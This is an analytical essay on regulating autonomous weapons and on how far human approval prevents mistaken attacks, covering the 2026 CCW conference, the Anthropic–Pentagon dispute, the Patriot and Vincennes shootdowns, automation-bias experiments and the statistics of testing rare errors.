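Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with a group of experts, and found no single combination of limits that suited every situation. If an enemy is likely to jam the link to the operator, for example, the other limits have to be tighter. They thought that some weapons aimed at objects might need no supervision in narrow circumstances, but that weapons aimed at people would probably always need it. The ICRC now wants to go further and prohibit weapons aimed at people outright.

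The American directive already requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended. The ICRC also wants limits on the time and area a commander can choose, but its list of restrictions doesn't specify them in hours or square kilometres, so two governments could accept the same rule and conduct very different missions.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 member states and regulates each type of weapon through a separate protocol. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their review conference in Geneva began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

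The conference instead told a group of government experts to draw up "an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it will be binding. The group can recommend a binding protocol when it reports in 2028. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the adopted text, compares the outcome with what governments had proposed:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
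|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal put to the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

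The compromise proposal had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's supporters then weakened it step by step to win over the two countries. At about two in the morning on the last night, the text still called for experts to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a lowest common denominator.

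The United States argued that governments could adopt a non-binding document immediately and revise it as technology changes. It repeated its 2018 argument that autonomy can protect civilians and added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

Most governments that took a position wanted more. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the count as including states that were only open to negotiating one. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North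 Korea voted against, and China abstained.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, with some justification. Under their previous mandate, the experts could only assemble elements for a possible instrument, but now they have to write one. The conference also endorsed the elements the experts had agreed in September, which call for suitable limits on the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations, and for the ability to stop a weapon where feasible. These closely resemble the limits Boulanin and colleagues proposed. So even the governments that oppose a treaty have accepted in principle that such limits are useful, though each can decide for itself what is suitable.

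The elements don't include either of the ICRC's prohibitions. Before the experts' final session in August, the ICRC (2026) asked them to add a ban on weapons that target people and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

The experts will next meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and their chair will brief the member states that November. The report due in 2028 also needs consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

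### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to a military can try to rule out a use in its contract, without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic tried to do this when it refused to allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons. In its public statement, Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". It objected that today's AI systems aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them would put American troops and civilians at risk. It said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

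Anthropic's position is narrower than the ICRC's. Anthropic objected to one technology at one time, and better evidence of reliability could remove the objection. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people no matter how reliable they became. Anthropic's refusal also does not apply to a Harpy or a ship's gun, since neither needs a model like Claude.

The conflict began on 9 January, when Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to agree. Amodei refused on the 26th. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede". It also reported the company's complaint that the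 Pentagon's latest wording did almost nothing to prevent use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the Pentagon's central reason was that a supplier's restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. That is a real risk. If commanders plan a defence around software and find during an attack that its supplier forbids the use they need, people could die before lawyers settle what the contract allows. A defender of the Pentagon could add that allowing "any lawful use" leaves in force the laws of war and the department's own rules on testing and approval. Officials who answer to an elected government would then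 decide which weapons are safe enough, and they know more than a supplier does about the mission and the alternatives.

But a supplier knows more than the Pentagon about how its model fails. If Anthropic judged its model's reliability correctly, removing its restriction would leave the weapon just as likely to attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon's testers would have to catch the problem. Ideally, the supplier would give its evidence to those testers, and a named official would have to answer it before accepting the risk. Neither a contractual ban nor an "any lawful use" clause guarantees this.

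On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. The case was about whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, so the ruling doesn't establish whether Claude could safely run a weapon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

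Other companies have accepted looser terms. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The wording it published at the time allowed all lawful purposes, but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive requires human judgment but not human approval of each attack, that clause may exclude little that the Pentagon's reviewers would approve. A year earlier, Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. One company's refusal therefore does little to prevent such weapons from being built, although it may keep that company's models out of them.

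### Verification, rivals and low-risk uses

A treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count a drone's missiles and measure its fuel tank, but whether it waits for human approval before attacking depends on software that its owner can change in minutes. The Altius can operate with or without that approval, and a ZIR drone needs only a preloaded mission to search for targets on its own. Some of the proposed limits are easier to check. For example, a small fuel tank restricts a drone's range whatever software it runs. Targeting records like those in the Senate bill could also help, if the weapon's owner handed them over.

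Rivals might also refuse to join a protocol, or join and cheat. A protocol binds only the countries that accept it, and the votes in 2026 suggest that several major military powers wouldn't. The ICRC concedes that military powers' reluctance to give up anti-personnel mines before their adversaries do has hampered efforts to eliminate them, but says the number of mine victims has still fallen greatly since the 1997 ban. Its best examples are bans adopted before anyone had fielded the weapon, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That precedent weakens as militaries continue to use autonomous drones in Ukraine.

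A country can reduce accidents by limiting its own weapons, though, even if its enemy doesn't. An army that limits its drones to half-hour flights will hit fewer of its own lorries. It may lose some military advantage, but how much depends on the weapon. Giving up autonomous missile defence could mean losing a ship and its crew, while giving up day-long autonomous patrols might make little difference if crews can approve the attacks.

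The ICRC would restrict most autonomous weapons instead of banning them, which leaves room for low-risk uses. It points out that armed forces already use nearly all of theirs under human supervision and mostly away from civilians. But one of its proposed restrictions seems too broad. It would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, which, taken literally, would stop a Ukrainian city from using an autonomous mode to shoot down a mass of incoming Shahed drones. A rule based on what the weapon could mistake for a target would fit this case better. It would let the defenders protect the people below, provided they kept airliners and friendly aircraft out of the airspace and considered where the debris would fall.

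## Whether a human operator prevents or limits accidents

People who disagree about autonomous weapons often disagree about how much a human operator can do. An operator might spot a wrong target and refuse the attack, or might approve it, discover the mistake and refuse the next one. Scharre's case for human approval needs only the later refusal, because it rests on damage potential. Evidence that operators approve wrong targets therefore doesn't refute his case unless it also shows that they keep doing so after discovering the mistake.

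### A British jet over Kuwait

The Patriot, an American air defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, led the US Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

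One was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. (Scharre gives the date as 24 March.) According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

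The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, several of which had made the mistake hard for the crew to catch:

- The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria that covered models from all over the world. A Tornado descending to land met them.
- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit showed it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.
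- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Accounts differ on how long they could have waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives them less than ten seconds to decide, while the British summary gives about a minute. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

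Scharre describes the accident as the failure of three independent safeguards: the computer's classification, the friend-or-foe system and the operator, but the operator depended heavily on the other two. The crew had no camera and a poor link to headquarters, so nearly everything they knew came from the two safeguards that had already failed. An operator in that position can add caution by waiting, but has little means of finding out that the machine is wrong.

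### An American jet over Iraq

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire at it.

On 2 April a Patriot unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired at once, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

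Accounts of the machine's error differ. Hawley says that radar interference had created a false track, that no ballistic missile existed, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it switched on its own seeker. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, says that the Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself. An American early warning aircraft was tracking the jet as friendly, and the Patriot operator hadn't looked at the track information before giving the order. A few seconds of checking might have saved the pilot if CNA is right, but on Hawley's account the operator would have had to notice that no other sensor was detecting the supposed missile.

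An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command's investigation also traced the accident to operators at two batteries, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

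### What the Army found and changed

American Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) were fratricides that killed three allied airmen. The batteries also did not fire on a great many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights. (The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) puts the number of batteries at 54.) The pilot of an American F-16 also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but hurt nobody.

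The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Board wanted operators to have more control and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the friend-or-foe identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises.

Hawley traced the crews' behaviour to decisions the Army had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Patriot community taught crews to trust the system "without question". The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*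 (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly aircraft.

The Air Force, which controls when Patriots may fire, made the quickest change. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, it withdrew the batteries' authority to shoot, even in self-defence, and they didn't fire again during the invasion. The Army later added satellite radios and improved the identification software. Instructors began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and to teach them how to question the system's classifications.

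Crews improved modestly. In a test of new software a few years later, Hawley's team found that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent". In 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements, partly because the Army had moved many experienced operators out of the test unit before the test. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script.

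The Patriot record is evidence against the claim that a person stops the first wrong attack. It gives some support to the claim that people stop later ones, since there were no more accidents after the second. But it was commanders, not the crews, who stopped them, and only after ten days and a second accident. The commanders' first remedy also contained the flaw that led to White's death. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the Patriots' areas after the final restriction, so nobody knows how well it would have worked under attack or what drawbacks it would have had.

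### Stopping the second attack

A commander who has ten days to react can do a great deal, but an operator may have only a minute. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser's crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was coming in to land, having mistaken it for a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's crew ejected and survived. About a minute later, the cruiser's crew fired at another F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

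TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation of the shootdown. The cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls for a ceasefire. The ship's friend-or-foe system had been failing intermittently, and the crew on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot, which they called wrong given all the information available to him, but they also found software faults in the Aegis combat system on other warships.

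In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles at them. If so, one person made the same mistake three times in quick succession, with no autonomous weapon involved. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot survived and that the Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

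CNA describes an older case that lasted longer. In Nasiriyah in 2003, American A-10 pilots attacked a company of US Marines at least eight times over about 20 minutes because the ground forces who called them in had said no friendly troops were north of a certain bridge. At least ten Marines died before anyone realised the mistake.

All of these people could have held their fire after the first attack, but they did not know it had been a mistake. Scharre's argument depends on the operator learning of the mistake, but a destroyed friendly jet looks much like a destroyed missile on a radar screen.

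A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a flawed drone proposes six wrong targets in a row. Its controller rejects one wrong target in ten and grounds the drone as soon as that happens. The expected number of wrong attacks is:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ ≈ 4.2

Training that doubled the controller's rejection rate to one in five would reduce the average to about three wrong attacks. If the controller still rejected only one in ten requests, but someone reported each wrong hit before the next request, the drone could make at most one wrong attack, and would make 0.9 on average. In this example, prompt reporting prevents more wrong attacks than doubling the rejection rate. The calculation treats each decision as an independent chance to notice the error, which is optimistic because a controller who believes a false label once will probably believe it again.

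Human operators sometimes learn of a mistake in time to limit the harm. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, American helicopter crews attacked three vehicles that their commanders took for an enemy convoy. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in bright clothing of a kind Afghan women wear. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties. The pilots would probably have kept firing if they had been unable to see the people they were shooting at.

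### Petrov and the Vincennes

The best-known example of a person correctly overruling a machine involved a warning system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new, so he reported a malfunction. According to Scharre, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

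Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning that was independent of the system that issued it. The Patriot crew had no such reason, since an anti-radiation missile attacking a radar in wartime was quite plausible. Petrov also had to depart from his instructions. A more obedient officer with the same doubts might have passed the warning on, although nobody knows how the Soviet leadership would have responded. This single success shows that human judgment can catch an error that no engineer foresaw, but not how often people get such decisions right.

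On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an early version of the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and one had picked up a military code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The captain had about four minutes to decide whether to fire.

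The inquiry concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. Here the people responsible for approving the firing introduced the error, and a system that had acted on the recorded altitude and code might not have fired. This doesn't show that automatic firing is safer in general, because in the Tornado's case the computer was wrong. People and machines fail differently enough for each to be a check on the other, provided that the person looks at the evidence before settling on an answer.

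The military was slow to apply the lesson. Hawley found that the Army's human-factors documents on the Patriot never mentioned the Vincennes, even though specialists had discussed the case widely.

### What experiments show

Automation bias is easier to measure in a laboratory than in a war. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They noticed 59% of the problems that the aid failed to point out, while people working without an aid noticed 97%. They also followed the aid's recommendation about 65% of the time when it was plainly contradicted by the gauges, which were correct and independent of the aid.

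*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a task closer to a military decision. Participants, 135 in one experiment and 423 in another, saw brief aerial images and judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a random answer. In the larger experiment, participants changed their answer about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones.

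The broadest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from either a computer or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator worse, which is a problem for militaries that train large numbers of drone crews quickly.

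Knowledgeable people can also be misled by a machine's errors. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for colleagues who received unaltered advice. Diagnosis differs from targeting, but these doctors were working in their own field.

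None of these experiments tested trained soldiers under fire. Members of the public have less skill, less at stake, more time and less fear than a Patriot crew. The percentages won't carry over to a battlefield, but the direction of the effect agrees with what Hawley saw among real crews. The experiments also provide little evidence about the second attack, because participants generally didn't see the consequences of a mistake before making their next decision.

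### Approval at machine speed

The argument over human approval intensified in 2026, mostly because of a strike that involved no autonomous weapon. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that at least 123 of the dead were children.

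AI's part in the strike remains uncertain. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported in September that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. The officials blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He wasn't speaking for the inquiry, and the Pentagon had not yet published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence.

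If the Bloomberg account is right, the strike resembles the Tornado case in that someone approved a target based on information that was already wrong when it reached them. Someone who compared the site with a recent photograph might have seen a school, which they could not have done from the database entry alone. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

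Witnesses also told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. ARI adds that fast fighting and jammed communications, the main reasons for wanting autonomy, are also the conditions in which operators rely on the machine most and have the least chance to intervene.

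In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human judgment in ground combat, even though his own judgment failed in Afghanistan in 2009. As a US Army Ranger officer, he approved firing on people whom radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated were the enemy. The shots wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI could have pointed out contradictions that day, but he wouldn't let it decide because he doubts that software can judge intent among rubble and civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

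CNA thinks the debate focuses too much on the person who pulls the trigger. It found that human misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers shot girls cutting grass with sickles after mistaking them for armed fighters. CNA concluded that making decisions earlier helped. From 2009, the international force studied normal civilian activity before operations and positioned snipers to reduce the need for artillery. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA would judge autonomous weapons by how often they hit the wrong people, whatever the operator's role.

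These positions are compatible, because planning can reduce the number of difficult decisions and an operator can still refuse the ones that remain. But planning can't help when the plan relies on an outdated database, as may have happened in Minab. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The software could catch outdated entries if it compares them with recent images, but if it draws on the same records, it will confirm the same mistakes faster.

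### When approval is a real safeguard

More time helps an operator only if they have information to check. The weapons officer over Serbia in 1999 needed 12 seconds to recognise a church because he had a camera, and he could steer the bomb. In Uruzgan, the commander had plenty of time but only one account, filtered by a drone crew. The crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours and still misled the commander. Analysts elsewhere were examining the same video and had reported children, but they could reach the ground force only through the crew, who didn't pass the report on.

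The operator's information also has to be independent of the machine's, and several sources that agree may not be independent. Ramos's three sources may all have started from the same belief about where the enemy was, in which case each would have seemed to confirm the others. Even a picture of the target won't expose the machine's mistake if an enemy has disguised the target well enough to fool the operator too.

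Crews need to train on cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley argues that they should learn from experience when to trust a system and when to look more closely, and he came to doubt that ordinary training could prepare anyone to supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. In his view, such a weapon is in practice fully automated if its crew is badly trained. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* notes that the Army still rates the readiness of Patriot units by their maintenance and equipment, not by the skill of their operators.

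Giving an operator too little work can be as harmful as giving them too much. An Army general described the Patriot operator's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Having to approve every attack keeps the operator involved, whereas in supervised operation they may have nothing to do for days. This advantage disappears in a mass attack. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports near-autonomous defence against large salvos of ballistic missiles, because operators who intervene too much could let some missiles through.

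Operators also need to be able to refuse an engagement without ruining their careers. If a commander treats every refusal as a failure, operators will soon learn to approve. The Patriot community had taught its crews to fire early, and a crew that didn't fire at a real missile could have died. The Army board's proposed reprimand discouraged firing early, but it came only after an accident.

A military could test most of this before relying on human approval as a safeguard:

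| Condition | What testers could measure |
|---|---|
| Time | Seconds left to refuse after the operator has seen the evidence |
| Independent information | Share of wrong targets the operator rejects when the machine's label is false |
| Training | The same share for an ordinary crew facing situations nobody warned them about |
| Workload | How far that share falls after hours of waiting, or when requests arrive at wartime speed |
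| Authority to refuse | How often operators refuse in exercises, and how commanders respond |
| News of mistakes | Time between a wrong hit and the operator learning of it |

The simplest way to test human approval is to plant false targets among real ones in an exercise. If crews reject 30 of 100 planted targets, approval prevents about 30% of first mistakes under those conditions, and a risk assessment shouldn't assume it prevents more. Testers also need to count the real targets that crews refuse, since an operator who rejected everything would reject every planted target too. To measure how well people prevent further mistaken attacks, testers would have to let one succeed in the simulation and count how many more the crew approve before someone tells them about the mistake.

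## Whether the likelihood of an accident can be estimated

Testers can plant 100 false targets in an exercise and measure how often operators reject them, because operators accept false targets often enough to count. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong thing once in 10,000 opportunities, its error rate is much harder to measure, because most exercises would end without an error. The military would then have to decide how much an error-free exercise proves.

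### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a weapon has the same chance, p, of making a wrong attack at every exposure, and that one exposure doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n exposures without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to be 95% confident look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no errors in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

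| Error rate | Clean trials needed to show that the weapon does better | Wrong attacks in two million exposures at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2 |

Scharre uses the 1 in 10,000 figure to show how easily people misjudge small probabilities. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot batteries had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft in 2003. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would lead to 200 shootdowns in two million encounters, though officials might reasonably approve a weapon that tests had verified as 99.99% safe. Two shootdowns actually happened, which would make the error rate one in a million, and commanders still stopped the Patriots from firing. Testers would have needed three million clean trials to show that the Patriot did better than that. The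 Pentagon's safety matrix has a level for hazards rarer than one in a million, but few test programmes could show that a weapon belongs there.

A test this strict would also reject some weapons that are safe enough. If the limit is 1 error in 10,000 exposures, a weapon that errs once in 30,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. If it makes one error, testers need about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same confidence. They may be tempted to blame the error on the test equipment and not count it, which would invalidate the result if the weapon was at fault.

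The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers might film 300 civilian lorries and take 100 images of each, for a total of 30,000. But software that recognises a lorry in one image will probably recognise it in the next. The test is therefore closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and supports only a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 100.

Testing is much better at exposing an unsafe weapon than at confirming that a weapon is very safe. If a weapon errs on average once in 100 exposures, 300 independent trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one error.

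### When the battlefield differs from the test

Even 30,000 independent trials describe only the conditions in which testers ran them. Suppose that none of the trials took place in snow. In good weather the weapon errs once in 10,000 exposures, but in snow it errs once in 20, and 1% of its exposures in war occur in snow. Its overall error rate is:

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/20 ≈ 6/10,000

This is six times the rate in good weather and would mean about 1,200 wrong attacks in two million exposures. Another 30,000 trials in good weather wouldn't reveal the problem, but 100 trials in snow almost certainly would. The choice of test conditions can therefore matter more than the number of trials.

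Snow is an obvious condition to test, but software that learns to recognise targets from example images can also fail for reasons its designers don't suspect, because they don't specify which features it uses. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, refers to a possibly apocryphal story about software that was meant to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Such software could get a perfect score on test pictures taken on the same days as its training pictures.

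UNIDIR also pointed out that engineers couldn't formally prove how such software would behave, though they can for some conventional programs. Methods may have improved since 2016, but a proof needs an exact statement of what the software must do, and nobody has exactly defined what every ambulance looks like to a camera.

Even common events in war are hard to measure. Bondar's and Kirichenko's 2025 estimates of how often attack drones in Ukraine succeed without onboard guidance don't overlap, although every flight gives a result. Wrong attacks are harder to measure because they are rarer and a crew may never learn of them.

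Software updates can also outpace testing. At 1,000 trials a day, 30,000 trials take a month, and a company that retrains its targeting software every fortnight will have replaced the version under test twice by then. Testers can run each new version on recorded images overnight, which should catch many new errors in familiar scenes. But if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same set of images, a pass is no longer good evidence of how the software will handle new ones. Someone has to keep part of the set hidden from the developers and replace that part regularly.

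An enemy makes the likelihood of an accident harder to estimate because it can deliberately create conditions in which the weapon fails. In the snow example, the weapon met its worst condition in 1% of exposures. If that condition were something an enemy could create, such as a type of disguise, it might occur in 20% of exposures. The overall error rate would then rise to about 1 in 100, even though the weapon had not changed. Testers can employ people to play the enemy, as the Pentagon's directive in effect requires, but those people have less time and less at stake than a real opponent.

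Makers of self-driving cars face some of the same difficulties, which they address partly through extensive road testing. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that Google's cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and that Google thought it needed considerably more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that choose their own targets.

Analysts may be able to estimate the likelihood of an accident in part by using semi-autonomous weapons. Such a weapon could record every target that its software would have attacked without permission, while a person continued to make the decisions. Analysts could later check those targets against what was really there. The trials would take place in real surroundings against a real enemy, and the software's mistakes would harm nobody unless the operator approved them. Finding out what was there would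 be difficult, because an object marked as an army lorry may have driven away before anyone could confirm it.

Estimates deserve most trust for weapons like a ship's gun, which meets few kinds of object in surroundings that change little.

### Accidents that nobody thinks to test for

The errors discussed so far each had a single cause, such as snow or a disguise. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who developed normal accident theory, was more concerned with accidents in which several small faults combine. He thought that systems are prone to these accidents if they have complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. Coupling is tight when there is so little slack between parts that a fault in one quickly affects the next. Perrow considered serious accidents in systems with both properties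 rare but inevitable in the long run, and in that sense "normal".

The textbook case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In Scharre's account, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that helped cool the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag for other equipment covered the control panel light that showed the valve's position. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened automatically and then stuck open, and the light that should have warned the operators failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

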